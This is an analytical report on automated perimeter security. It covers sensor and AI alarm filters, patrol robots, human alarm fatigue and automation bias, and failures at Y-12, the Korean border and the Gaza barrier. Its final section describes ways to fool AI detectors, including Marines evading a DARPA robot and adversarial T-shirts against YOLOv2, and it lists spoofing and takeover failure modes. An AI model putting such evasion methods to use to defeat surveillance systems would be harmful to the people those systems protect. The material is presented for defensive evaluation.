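He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DUPLE*, measured how well programs classify recordings from fiber-optic sensors on a kind of fence they weren't trained on. One of their two data sets has 707 recordings from a barbed wire fence and a fence that includes wire mesh. Each recording shows background noise, climbing, rain or a blow to the fence. The researchers trained each program on one fence and tested it on the other. Four standard neural networks classified between 22 and 42 percent of the recordings correctly, while random guessing would get 25 percent. The researchers' own method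 reached 63 percent, using five labeled recordings of each kind of event from the new fence.

Results varied just as much in the second data set, which covers three structures. The new method's F1 score, which combines missed events and wrong labels, was 95 percent on netting, 82 percent on a railing and 52 percent on a concrete wall. He and colleagues note that most earlier studies trained and tested at the same site or mixed recordings from all sites. High scores from such studies are a poor guide to performance on a new fence. The first data set included rain as an event, but the study did not test how well the programs detect a climber during a storm. On the barbed-wire fence, the new method's representation of climbing overlapped noticeably with those of rain and background noise, which a security filter most needs to tell apart from climbing.

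Vision-language models, which take in video along with written instructions, might not need training at each site. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on two public sets of surveillance video. The task was to detect abnormal behavior in clips of one to three seconds. When the model flagged a clip, it was nearly always right, but in most runs it flagged fewer than 10 percent of the abnormal clips.

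The model did much better when the researchers told it which kinds of behavior to look for, such as fighting and theft. Its best run on one data set found 53 percent of the abnormal clips, and 81 percent of the clips it flagged were abnormal. Its best run on the other data set found 34 percent. Much stronger models now exist and may well find more. But the improvement came from listing known behaviors, and a site cannot list an attack that nobody has thought of. Neither data set consists of perimeter footage, and the results do not separate good weather from bad.

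Language models can also give a wrong explanation that sounds right, so a guard who gets a caption with each alarm still needs to see the video. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that invented details could lead people to misread events in safety-critical settings. The method it describes is not meant for real-time use.

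Two studies from outside security measured alarms in the field. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) tested a program that recognizes African forest animals on video from the edge of a park in Uganda, where farmers want warning of wildlife that raids crops. In this setting, wild animals are the intruders and domestic animals cause nuisance alarms. The new version eliminated all 11 of the previous version's nuisance alarms, but it missed five real intrusions, up from three. These numbers are too small to show that the new version misses more intrusions in general, though one would expect that trade-off. *DeepForestVisionV2* also warns users not to treat the program's confidence scores as true probabilities, so an operator who discarded every alarm scored below 5 percent would not know how many were real.

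The other field trial, in *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026), lasted a week and recorded 113 movements. Of these, 93 had causes such as plants, birds and passing vehicles. The other 20 were staged intrusions, fewer than the 30 crossings the NRC recommends for a single zone. The weather was never worse than light rain and moderate wind, so the trial doesn't show how the system performs in snow, fog or storms.

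Better measures of how well these programs perform are becoming more common. *SagnacAssisted Enhanced OTDR for Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2026) compares fiber-sensing programs by nuisance alarms, missed events and speed as well as accuracy. Accuracy alone is not very informative where intrusions are as rare as they are at the missile fields.

### Why a filter can fail unnoticed

Developers can learn how a filter handles wind, rain and animals from a few months of recordings at any outdoor site. But real intrusions are too rare to test on, so they have to use staged crossings or recordings of familiar events.

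The 35 successful crossings in Sandia's trial are good evidence about people who cross as the testers did, on similar ground and in similar weather. The 95 percent confidence figure accounts for chance in the sample, but not for the possibility that a real intruder would behave differently. Repeating the same crossings more times would not change that. A filter for rare attacks needs testers who try things its designers did not expect, so the NRC's request to Sandia matters more than another hundred ordinary crossings.

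When a sensor raises too many false alarms, guards complain, technicians investigate, and the alarm log shows which zone they come from. If a filter started to discard real alarms, the guards would not notice, because a quieter control room is what the filter is meant to produce. A change in the fence, new plants or a software update could cause this fault.

Managers who adjust a filter in response to complaints will also tend to make it stricter, because guards report every nuisance alarm but hardly anyone can report an intruder whom the system missed. The alarm log will then show fewer nuisance alarms, but it won't show any intruders the stricter filter missed.

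Regular test crossings are the best protection, provided they check the whole system, including the filter. One testing option that Horowitz describes includes a weekly performance test. If a filter has begun to discard one real alarm in five, a site that runs one test crossing a week can expect to see a failure after about five weeks. If the site waited for real intruders, at one a year, it would take about five years, and someone would still have to find out that the intrusion had happened.

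Reviewing a sample of discarded alarms is less useful. If guards check one in every hundred, they have a 1 percent chance of finding an alarm that a particular intruder caused. The review can still show that a filter has started to mislabel common events, which may be an early sign of a wider fault. Weekly crossings can also miss faults, because a filter could keep recognizing testers who always walk the same way while it discards other intrusions.

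Sensors can also fail without any visible sign, which is why Roehrig noted in 1990 that they need periodic tests. A filter adds a second place where an alarm can be lost. It may discard real alarms only for one kind of intruder in one kind of weather, and that fault is harder to find than a dead sensor.

### Sending a machine to look

If neither the sensors nor the software can show what caused an alarm, a person or a robot has to go and look. Sandia built robots for this in the 1980s. An indoor robot could drive itself to a sensor that had gone off, sending back video on the way, and could also stand in for a broken sensor. An outdoor version, a converted Jeep Cherokee, followed mapped roads at up to 24 kilometers an hour and stayed within half a meter of its intended path on average.

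Roehrig also expected security sensors to produce many more nuisance alarms on a moving vehicle, because manufacturers design most of them for rigid posts and carefully cleared ground. A robot that helps guards assess alarms can therefore also add new ones, unless its own software filters them.

The Nevada National Security Site, the former nuclear test site, began using robots in 2010. NNSA's *New Robots Improve Security While Reducing Costs* (2010) describes the first of three Mobile Detection Assessment Response System (MDARS) vehicles. General Dynamics had been developing the design since 1993. The vehicle patrolled remote areas on random routes at up to 20 miles an hour and could run for more than half a day without refueling. It also read radio tags to check inventory, gates and locks.

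An operator in a command center could start or postpone a patrol but did not otherwise need to act until the robot came across something. The operator then assessed the scene by video, talked to anyone there through a speaker, and could take over the driving. The U.S. Department of Energy's *HSS Helps Pioneer "Robot" Patrol Technology* adds that the robots were unarmed, contrary to a website's report that they carried live missiles.

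NNSA estimated that the robots would save $6 million on cameras, towers, lights, trenches and motion sensors, plus $1 million a year on guards and maintenance. Route Fifty's *Robots guard nuclear test site* gave those savings for each robot, which would total $18 million and $3 million a year for all three. Neither official account gives the figures per robot, and the Energy Department gives them for the use of MDARS as a whole, so the lower figures are safer to use.

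Both official accounts describe the robots' launch, so the savings are forecasts and the accounts don't show how the robots performed in later years. Both compare the robots with equipment NNSA would otherwise have had to build, which is reasonable for empty desert but not for a site that already has cameras. Neither account gives the purchase price, the number of intruders the robots detected or how often guards still had to go out.

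Travel time limits what any patrol robot can do. In the invented example at the start, the barriers held for twelve minutes after the first alarm, and the guards needed ten, including the time to find its cause. A robot a mile away, traveling at 20 miles an hour, would take three minutes to arrive. If the guards waited for its pictures instead of checking a fixed camera that showed the place at once, they would arrive a minute too late. They could leave when the robot does, but then the robot would save them few trips. Robots make more sense where a camera is missing or broken, or where the thing to protect has moved.

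Researchers have since tried walking robots, which can go where a vehicle cannot. *Application of Semi-Autonomous Robots in Nuclear Security* (Bonner, 2024) describes a project by Brookhaven National Laboratory and the University of Massachusetts Lowell that examines whether moving sensors have benefits over fixed ones. The project uses Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in several security scenarios at the university's research reactor. The abstract lists extra security and lower cost as possible benefits but gives no measurements of either.

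### Robot guards for hire

Companies now rent out robots as a security service. Koetsier (2026), in *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever*, reports a five-year contract between the robot company Asylon and the security firm Securitas. It covers 26 machines, including drones and robot dogs based on Spot, at an unnamed US critical infrastructure organization. The price is about $131,000 per machine per year, including software and support from human teams.

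Koetsier also reports that crime indices fell by 13 percent at logistics companies that use these systems, but gives no comparison sites, dates or number of crimes, so the fall could have other causes. Logistics companies face ordinary crime, which a visible robot may well deter. A data center that holds model weights also has to worry about a few highly capable intruders, and a drop in ordinary crime does not show that a robot would detect them.

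An operator of such a data center should ask how many alarms the robots checked, how often they showed the true cause, and how often a guard still had to go. None of the claims for robots described here, from NNSA's in 2010 to Asylon's in 2026, comes with an independent measurement of any of these. The evidence for DMA is better because Sandia has published counts of alarms and crossings, although DMA's developers ran the tests.

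The Energy Department expected MDARS to reduce injuries among guards and maintenance workers by keeping them out of dangerous places at night, which is plausible in a remote desert. But robots can also hurt people, and the risk to bystanders is greater at a port or warehouse, where people are always around. Roehrig intended Sandia's driverless Jeep for roads with controlled access and little traffic, and wanted better obstacle detection before any field trial.

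Nearly everyone a robot meets while answering an alarm will be harmless, such as a maintenance worker or a lost visitor. More nuisance alarms therefore mean more risky encounters, so a better filter would make the robots safer as well as reduce how often they are sent out. To judge the danger, a buyer would need to know how many collisions and injuries occur per hour that robots patrol among people. Neither NNSA's savings estimate nor Asylon's crime figure includes these rates.

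*US Air Force seeks 'rapidly deployable' drone swarms for base security* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Air Force has asked small businesses to propose swarms of AI-controlled drones that cargo planes could carry to its bases. The drones would defend the base and any parked aircraft autonomously. Responses are due by October 21, 2026. A swarm that defends a base by itself could act on a misjudged alarm before a guard has seen a picture, whereas the same mistake by a robot dog usually just wastes a guard's time. The request is an early step, so there is no performance to measure yet. Bidders will need to show how the drones tell an attacker from a mechanic, and which decisions a person would make.

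## The people who watch the alarms

A guard who receives an alarm has to believe it, look in the right place and act on what is there. The middle term of JAEA's formula is the chance that all of this happens. That chance varies, even within one control room, with how often the equipment has been wrong before, how long the shift has been quiet, and how readily the guard accepts the software's reports.

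### Distrust, boredom and deference

People tend to answer an alarm about as often as they expect it to be real. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them, and 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were real. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. The others answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

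If guards at F.E. Warren behaved like the students in the experiment, they would answer fewer than one alarm a year out of 18,720, because roughly one alarm in 20,800 is real. But the guards have to respond whatever they expect to find, while the students had no such rule and nothing to lose. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people do when left to themselves than of what trained guards do under orders.

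Attention also fades when little happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), British airmen spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial one step at a time, and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second, and they did not recover after that. The jumps came 12 times every half hour, while a guard at a missile silo may never see an intruder.

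People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even without a long shift. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Some of these misses happened because volunteers pressed a key too hastily. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer, which is a good reason to let guards reopen an alarm they have just closed.

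When a machine is usually right, though, people stop checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that pointed out important events. When the computer failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students using it took that action about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

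Experts also follow automated advice when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy dropped from 82 percent to about 45 percent.

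A guard who checks pictures that software has already labeled does a similar job. Suppose the software labels 5 percent of real intruders as animals but still shows every picture to a guard. If the guard catches 80 percent of these mistakes, the share of intruders missed falls to 1 percent. If the guard catches only 20 percent, as the inexperienced radiologists did, it falls only to 4 percent, so the human check adds very little. The real figure for guards could be better or worse than for radiologists. A site could measure it by showing its guards some pictures with deliberately wrong labels.

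Distrust and deference need opposite remedies. Cutting nuisance alarms makes guards more willing to believe the remaining alarms, but also more willing to believe the software when it detects nothing. A filter like DMA may therefore fix guards' distrust of alarms but make them defer too much to the software.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, holds most of the country's bomb-grade uranium in a building called the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility. The plant's security budget for fiscal year 2012 was about $150 million. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, an 82-year-old nun, a housepainter and a gardener cut through three fences around the building. They spray-painted slogans on the building, splashed it with blood and beat on it with hammers.

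The fullest public account is the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), published a month later. It shows how differently the equipment and the people performed.

| Equipment | What it did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors at the fences | Raised a number of alarms | Did not promptly send an officer |
| Fixed camera covering the breach | Nothing, because it had been out of service for about six months | Gave its repair a low priority |
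| Movable camera | Showed the protesters as they breached the barriers | The officer operating it failed to notice them |
| Local alarm | Sounded | An officer silenced it without looking outside |

No machine picked up the hammering, but officers heard it and assumed it was maintenance workers. The first officer to drive to the building stayed in the patrol vehicle, taking a phone call from a supervisor, and noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender. The officer let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks, and did not draw a weapon. A supervisor then arrived and secured the scene.

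Detection therefore worked. An Energy Department assessment in May 2012 had found that the plant's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this finding but pointed out that the assessment had covered only the alarm system. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that September that guards should have been on the scene within one or two minutes of the first alarms. Officials would not state the actual delay in public. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, gives the delay as 20 minutes.

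Distrust of the alarms explains part of the delay. Inspector General Gregory Friedman testified that "critters and squirrels" caused a huge number of alarms and that the guards had grown "numb" to them. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Audit shows security gaps persist at nuclear weapons complex*, investigators concluded that the staff had learned to ignore the sensors because of such persistent alarms.

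Mistaking the hammering for maintenance work was more reasonable than it sounds. Officers told the Office of Inspector General that maintenance crews often turned up in the dark without notice. NNSA questioned this. The office that oversees each shift confirmed that roofers and repair crews did work early in the morning, but said the guards' employer was part of the process for approving the work. The inspector general could not reconcile the two accounts. Either way, workers must have done almost all the earlier hammering on walls at Y-12, so an officer who judged by the noise alone would nearly always have been right.

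That night, however, the noise came from a building whose perimeter alarms had gone off. Animals could have explained the alarms and approved maintenance could have explained the hammering, but neither explained both. Nobody at Y-12 connected the two, and the guards' habit of using cell phones made that harder. Site rules made encrypted radio their main means of communication, and on a shared channel every officer would have heard what the others reported.

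The equipment failures also had human causes. Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant" instead of "critical", which allowed repairs to wait, while the Pantex weapons plant in Texas rated its own as critical. An Energy Department inspector told the House hearing that one of the two broken cameras took 24 hours to fix and the other needed only a circuit breaker reset. Another security feature, which the inspector general did not name, had also failed. It would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they got past the first fence. No one knew when it had failed, because the routine tests checked only whether a device was sending a signal.

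When equipment broke, the plant used what it called compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to check whenever a sensor without a working camera went off. This made the site more dependent on its guards just as it was cutting back on them. In December 2011, NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, partly because of new technology. The guard contractor ended nightly interior patrols, reduced roving patrols and announced plans to cut 70 jobs.

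Managers had a similar problem to the guards. They received a daily report of all degraded equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the failures. Thomas D'Agostino, who headed NNSA, told the hearing that with too many indicators "the real indicator gets lost in the noise". Federal officials at the site believed they could no longer intervene if the contractor had identified a fault and put a compensatory measure in place. Their quarterly reports drew on the contractors' self-assessments and were favorable.

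The protesters took no uranium. The plant suspended nuclear operations while it retrained its staff, and the guard company lost its contract. According to *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists column by two POGO staff members, the only person fired by October 2012 was Kirk Garland, the first guard on the scene. The stated reason was that he had turned his back on the protesters. Garland did not recall doing so, and the nun, Megan Rice, said she never saw him look away.

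A quicker response might have ended worse. Friedman testified that marksmen on the guard force might have tried to shoot the protesters if they had had a clear view. The guards needed both to notice the three intruders sooner and to recognize that they were unarmed.

### A new alarm system on old sensors

Y-12 was already replacing its alarm system when the protesters broke in. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) traces the project to 2004, although POGO describes the replacement as a result of the break-in. The new system, Argus, came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and was supposed to combine alarms and access control. The project finished on schedule and within budget in 2013, at a cost of more than $50 million.

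To save money, the plant kept its old sensors and the cabinets that held their wiring. Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, so connecting it to the old sensors had much the same effect as lowering their thresholds. False and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent. From May 2012 to July 2014, they averaged more than 35 percent of the alarms operators handled each month. Operators told the auditors that the constant distraction made it harder to do their jobs.

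The audit does not break down the remaining alarms. Intruders cannot have caused them all, and many probably came from authorized work, such as staff opening an alarmed door. Alarms at Y-12 therefore meant danger even more rarely than the 35 percent figure implies.

The dates in the audit suggest that Argus may have contributed to the failure in 2012, although the audit does not make this connection. Users raised concerns in June 2011, almost six months before the changeover began, so the extra alarms had probably started by the night of the break-in. ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014) describes a separate Energy Department review that found another connection between Argus and the failure. Budget pressure had led managers to move maintenance workers onto the Argus installation, and the backlog of broken security equipment grew. The review also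 found that headquarters had recommended fewer alarm technicians after the site had asked for more.

Operators also had to cope with poor displays. The maps in Argus slowed operators down by showing parking lots and other clutter, and some places had different names from those in the old system. By October 2011, users had listed almost 200 problems, 36 of them critical. The project manager put off fixing them until after the changeover, and security officials were asked not to bring them up at daily meetings. A consulting team later estimated that a full solution would cost about $300 million, although NNSA said the true cost was unknown.

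### South Korea's border

South Korea promoted the surveillance system on its border with the North as a replacement for foot patrols. Kim's *S. Korean military finds vulnerabilities in inter-Korean border surveillance system* lists thermal imagers, cameras and optical sensors along the fence. Four border crossings between 2020 and 2022 led to official inquiries or public apologies, and the failures came at different steps.

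| Crossing | What the equipment did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020, to the North | Recorded the man seven times | Took him for floating debris |
| November 2020, to the South | Fence sensors gave no alarm | Caught him hours later |
| February 2021, to the South | Recorded the man ten times and raised two alarms | Missed both alarms and the first eight recordings |
| January 2022, to the North | Recorded the man at the fence and raised an alarm | Went to the fence, found nothing and closed the case |

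The military learned of the July 2020 crossing eight days later, from North Korean reports. Yang reports in *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea* that investigators then found that a recorder had malfunctioned. They recovered 64 deleted files but not the thermal footage from that night. If North Korea had not reported the crossing, the South might never have counted it as a failure, and there may be other failures it has not counted.

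In November 2020, the equipment itself failed on the front line guarded by the South Korean military, which spent about three weeks finding out why. A senior officer admitted that month that troops could not inspect the fence every time something suspicious happened, Choi reports in *Defector's entry exposes diminishing military readiness at border*. The Border Patrol had the same difficulty with its ground sensors.

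The man who came south in February 2021 swam for about six hours and landed at 1:05 a.m. Coastal cameras recorded him five times in the next 33 minutes, and the system raised two alarms. Three hours later, other cameras recorded him three more times without raising any alarms, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021). A soldier first noticed him on a screen at 4:16 a.m. The report reached the main headquarters staff 31 minutes later, and troops caught him at about 7:27 a.m.

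South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff blamed soldiers for not following procedure. But Daum News' *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer* reports that the soldiers were busy with other tasks when the alarms went off. Their division guarded 30 kilometers of land border and 70 kilometers of coast, while other divisions guarded 25 to 40 kilometers of land border. It also had no reserve brigade, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *A North Korean Defector Was Caught on Surveillance Cameras 10 Times*. Discipline may well have been poor, but even disciplined soldiers will miss some alarms if they have other duties.

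In January 2022, the soldiers did respond. Six of them went to the fence, looked for damage and reported nothing wrong, although a person can climb a fence without damaging it. Others played back the video but watched the wrong few minutes because the recording server's clock was about four minutes off. Yang reports in *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea* that staff were supposed to synchronize the clocks twice a day but had not done it properly. The head of the battalion's control room then closed the case without telling the commander.

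At 9:17 p.m., a thermal imager picked the man up again inside the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land between the two countries. He was heading north, but the battalion commander assumed he was coming south. By 10:49 p.m. he had crossed. Reports differ on when he climbed the fence. Yang gives 12:51 p.m., while Daum News' *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times* gives 6:36 p.m. and says 12:51 was an earlier sighting. The later time is more plausible, because the Daum News report also says the search began around three hours after he climbed the fence.

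Like the officers at Y-12, the commander relied on what usually happens. According to the Associated Press (2022), about 34,000 North Koreans have reached the South since the late 1990s, and about 30 went back in the decade before this crossing. But an alarm on the fence had gone off earlier that day, and someone who had just climbed the fence from the southern side would be walking north. The commander might have corrected his guess if he had known about the alarm, but the control room had already dismissed it.

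### What a human in the loop needs

Having a person make the decision, which defenders of automated security often cite, is a safeguard only if that person has enough time, the right information and the authority to act.

A site can estimate whether its operators will have time to check every alarm. If the 20-zone perimeter in the earlier example has as many alarms as the NRC's goal allows, one comes every 36 minutes. An operator who takes a minute to check each one spends about 3 percent of the shift on them. On the southwest border, with an alert every 44 seconds in each sector, an operator who took a minute over each would fall behind at once. Operators who have enough time can still make bad decisions. The South Korean battalion had an hour and a half between the thermal sighting and the crossing, and spent part of it acting on the wrong assumption.

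Guards need information that shows what caused an alarm at the moment it happened. Y-12's officers had no working fixed camera at the breach, and the South Korean soldiers had good recordings but an inaccurate clock. Guards also need to know what is broken and who is supposed to be working outside. Y-12's officers often discovered a camera was not working only when they tried to use it after an alarm.

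The rules should make it easy to escalate an alarm and hard to dismiss one. In January 2022 they did the opposite, because one man could close the case alone. Requiring a second person to agree before anyone closes an unexplained alarm would add little work at a site with a few dozen alarms a day. The second person would have to review the evidence separately, because otherwise the two may agree with each other as readily as people agree with software.

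Guards also need clear orders. Poneman (2012), in *Statement of Hon. Daniel B. Poneman*, told Congress that the duty supervisor at Y-12 had expected a response to alarms that differed from the written plans. If the plan requires an officer to go out at every alarm, a supervisor who thinks this wastes time may pressure the officer not to. Federal officials who knew about the broken cameras believed they had no power to order repairs.

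Even a guard with all three can grow bored or stop believing the alarms, so a site can't treat human review as an independent backup. JAEA's formula gives the right answer only if the figure for assessment comes from people working with that site's real alarms. A figure from an exercise, where everyone knows an intruder is coming, will be too high.

### What sites have tried

Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day of the break-in. By March 2013 it was repairing them in an average of 6.5 hours, according to Poneman's testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). The practice came from Pantex, where Poneman knew of no similar break-in. Pantex is far from most cities and may see fewer protesters, so its record is weak evidence that fast repairs keep intruders out. Fast repairs do give guards a working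 picture more of the time, but they don't make the equipment reliable, and one Y-12 camera failed again within days of its repair.

NNSA's rules already required fixed cameras for assessing alarms, or movable ones locked in position, but the Y-12 guard force had misunderstood the rules. A fixed camera always shows the same stretch of fence, so the operator does not have to find the right view first. *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013) reports that the plant later replaced all its perimeter cameras and added staff to the alarm station. The plant's update called the changes "highly effective" and cited fewer false and nuisance alarms and two successful exercises against mock attackers. The auditors' figures, which run to July 2014, suggest that the alarm problem was far from solved.

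Mackworth's experiments support rotation. Airmen who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. Few control rooms could keep half their operators resting, but they could switch people between the screens and other work. Neither Y-12's list of improvements nor the South Korean military's promises appear to include limits on how long someone watches.

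Staged alarms could offset the rarity of real intrusions by giving guards something to find. If each of F.E. Warren's 15 alert facilities received one staged alarm a month, about one alarm in 100 would need a real response. Raising that to one in ten would take between two and three staged alarms a week at each facility. Short, intensive drills may be more practical. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reports that people missed fewer rare targets after brief bursts of practice in which targets were common and people were told immediately whether they were right. The research on rarity and practice tested people searching pictures, so it applies best to guards who assess alarms on a screen.

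Tests are only useful if the guards don't know what is coming. In 2004, the inspector general found that two people on the Y-12 guard force had seen computer simulations of four test scenarios beforehand. The inspector general also heard of improper conduct in tests at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. POGO reports that guards cheated again on evaluations after the 2012 break-in. The Energy Department responded to the break-in by adding tests with little or no notice.

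South Korea has had trouble carrying out its remedies. After the July 2020 crossing, the military ordered border units to inspect their drainage channels by August. The division involved in the February 2021 crossing had not inspected its channels, and the swimmer came through one that the division did not know existed. Several of the measures the military then announced, including better discipline and better use of the surveillance equipment, repeated promises it had made after the two crossings in 2020. After the January 2022 crossing, it promised to upgrade the equipment.

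South Korean troops have had at least one success since. In July 2025, they identified and tracked a man as he crossed from the North and took him into custody, according to MPR News' *North Korean crosses the heavily fortified border to South Korea* (2025). A single crossing can't show whether the upgrades were responsible.

In June 2013, less than a year after the break-in at Y-12, a driver without permission to enter said that guards had waved her through the plant's main entrance. Federal officials confirmed that the guards had not followed procedure, and the plant suspended three officers and a supervisor.

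## Deceiving or disabling an automated guard

The intruders at Y-12 and on the South Korean border got past the guards without any known attempt to deceive or disable the equipment. A more capable attacker would probably try one or the other, and automated equipment can fail under such an attack in four ways.

| Failure | What happens | What the control room sees |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The sensor picks up the intruder, but the software takes the reading for something harmless | Nothing, or a harmless label |
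| Spoofing | Someone feeds the equipment a false signal, and it reports something untrue | A normal scene, or an alarm where nobody is |
| Loss of power or communications | Sensors, cameras or guns stop working or can no longer send and receive | Blank screens or a fault warning |
| Takeover | Someone else controls the software | Whatever that person chooses |

When screens go blank, guards know that something is wrong. With the other failures, they may notice nothing unusual. Those failures also need different remedies, since a backup battery won't stop software from mistaking a climber for a deer.

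### Intruders the software does not recognize

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a well-known recognition failure in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Business Insider, a team from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, spent six days with a group of Marines training a robot to detect people. The team then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, and two others giggled as they moved under a cardboard box. The robot detected neither pair, according to WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023).

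HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reports that the software had learned to detect people walking, and nobody in the training had moved the way these Marines did. A guard watching the same video would have immediately spotted people giggling under a box. Scharre heard the story from a source called "Phil", and it concerns one experimental system, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate for commercial products. It does illustrate the problem with testing only ordinary crossings.

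Altered clothing can also defeat a detector. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed T-shirts with a pattern designed to confuse YOLOv2, a widely used detection program, and filmed people wearing them. The program missed the wearer in 57 percent of the video frames, compared with 18 percent for an earlier pattern.

A camera takes many frames of anyone crossing a fence, so the chance of missing a person entirely is lower than the 57 percent failure rate per frame. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in ten frames in a row would be 0.57 to the tenth power, or about 0.4 percent. The true chance is higher because a person who fools the program in one frame will probably fool it in the next. YOLOv2 dates from 2016, and a pattern designed against it may do little against a newer program. But an attacker could design another pattern, so a site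 has to test the software it uses.

### What the Gaza barrier was for

On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through the barrier between Gaza and Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Much of the barrier's surveillance and firepower depended on equipment that soldiers operated remotely, and the attackers disabled enough of it that commanders could not see what was happening.

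PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, an investigation with The Washington Post, describes a 20-foot fence that ran for about 40 miles above a concrete wall meant to block tunnels. Towers carried cameras, radar and infrared sensors, and seven balloons carried cameras that could see in every direction. Remotely operated machine guns stood every few hundred yards. Soldiers called lookouts watched the video in control rooms near the border.

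Most of the money was spent underground. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, reports that the above-ground fence received 122 million of an estimated 5 billion shekels, or about 2.4 percent. Officials had also promised robots and autonomous systems. An unnamed officer told N12 that two robots patrolled when journalists came and otherwise did nothing.

When the barrier was new, the Defense Ministry official in charge of it said it would prevent infiltration above ground. According to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, the military's own inquiries later described the fence only as a way to handle riots and to delay or disrupt small infiltrations. An officer told N12 that it was meant to hold attackers for 15 minutes. The Defense Ministry replied that it had built the fence to stop infiltration, not a mass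 breach with explosives, and that the sensors had given early warning.

A 15-minute delay is useful only if enough soldiers can arrive in that time. But senior officers believed the wall, the remote surveillance and the guns reduced the need for soldiers at the border, according to *How years of Israeli failures on Hamas led to a devastating attack*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Deccan Herald. The worst case they planned for was about 70 attackers at two places, Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*.

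Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave* reports 671 soldiers in the area that morning, while Middle East Eye reports 767. In the first half hour, 1,175 attackers crossed, outnumbering the soldiers by at least three to two. By noon, about 5,500 people had come through 114 breaches.

### How the barrier failed

The attack began at 6:29 a.m. with a barrage of rockets. Drones and gunfire then damaged cameras, communications antennas and remote guns. Survivors told military investigators that all their screens went off "in almost the exact same second". BBC's *Six hours at hands of Hamas* reports that the screens at the Nahal Oz base started to go dark as gunmen kept shooting at the cameras. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* reports that a military spokesperson denied rumors of a cyberattack. On that account, the system failed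 because it lost its sensors and communications, not because anyone took over its software.

Some of the guns worked. PBS describes video of one tower firing at attackers near Kissufim, and an officer at Nahal Oz tried to shoot by remote control. PBS confirmed attacks on at least two gun towers but could not tell how badly they were damaged, so it is unclear what share of the guns the attackers disabled.

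Three of the seven balloons were already out of service, including the one at Nahal Oz, which soldiers expected to be fixed the next day. Roni Lifshitz, a former lookout who served there for more than a year, testified that the balloons were down for most of that time and that cameras often broke down, according to The Times of Israel. As at Y-12, people had grown used to working without equipment that the defense plan relied on.

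The loss of communications also hampered the military's response beyond the fence. Dany Tirza, a retired colonel who once ran the military's fence administration, told PBS that command of the whole area depended on one control system. When the attackers disabled it, helicopters arrived but could not shoot, because nobody on the ground could tell the crews which people were Israeli. Two hours into the attack, military headquarters was receiving reports of only 55 percent of the incidents under way, and by 10:00 a.m. the figure had risen to 61 percent.

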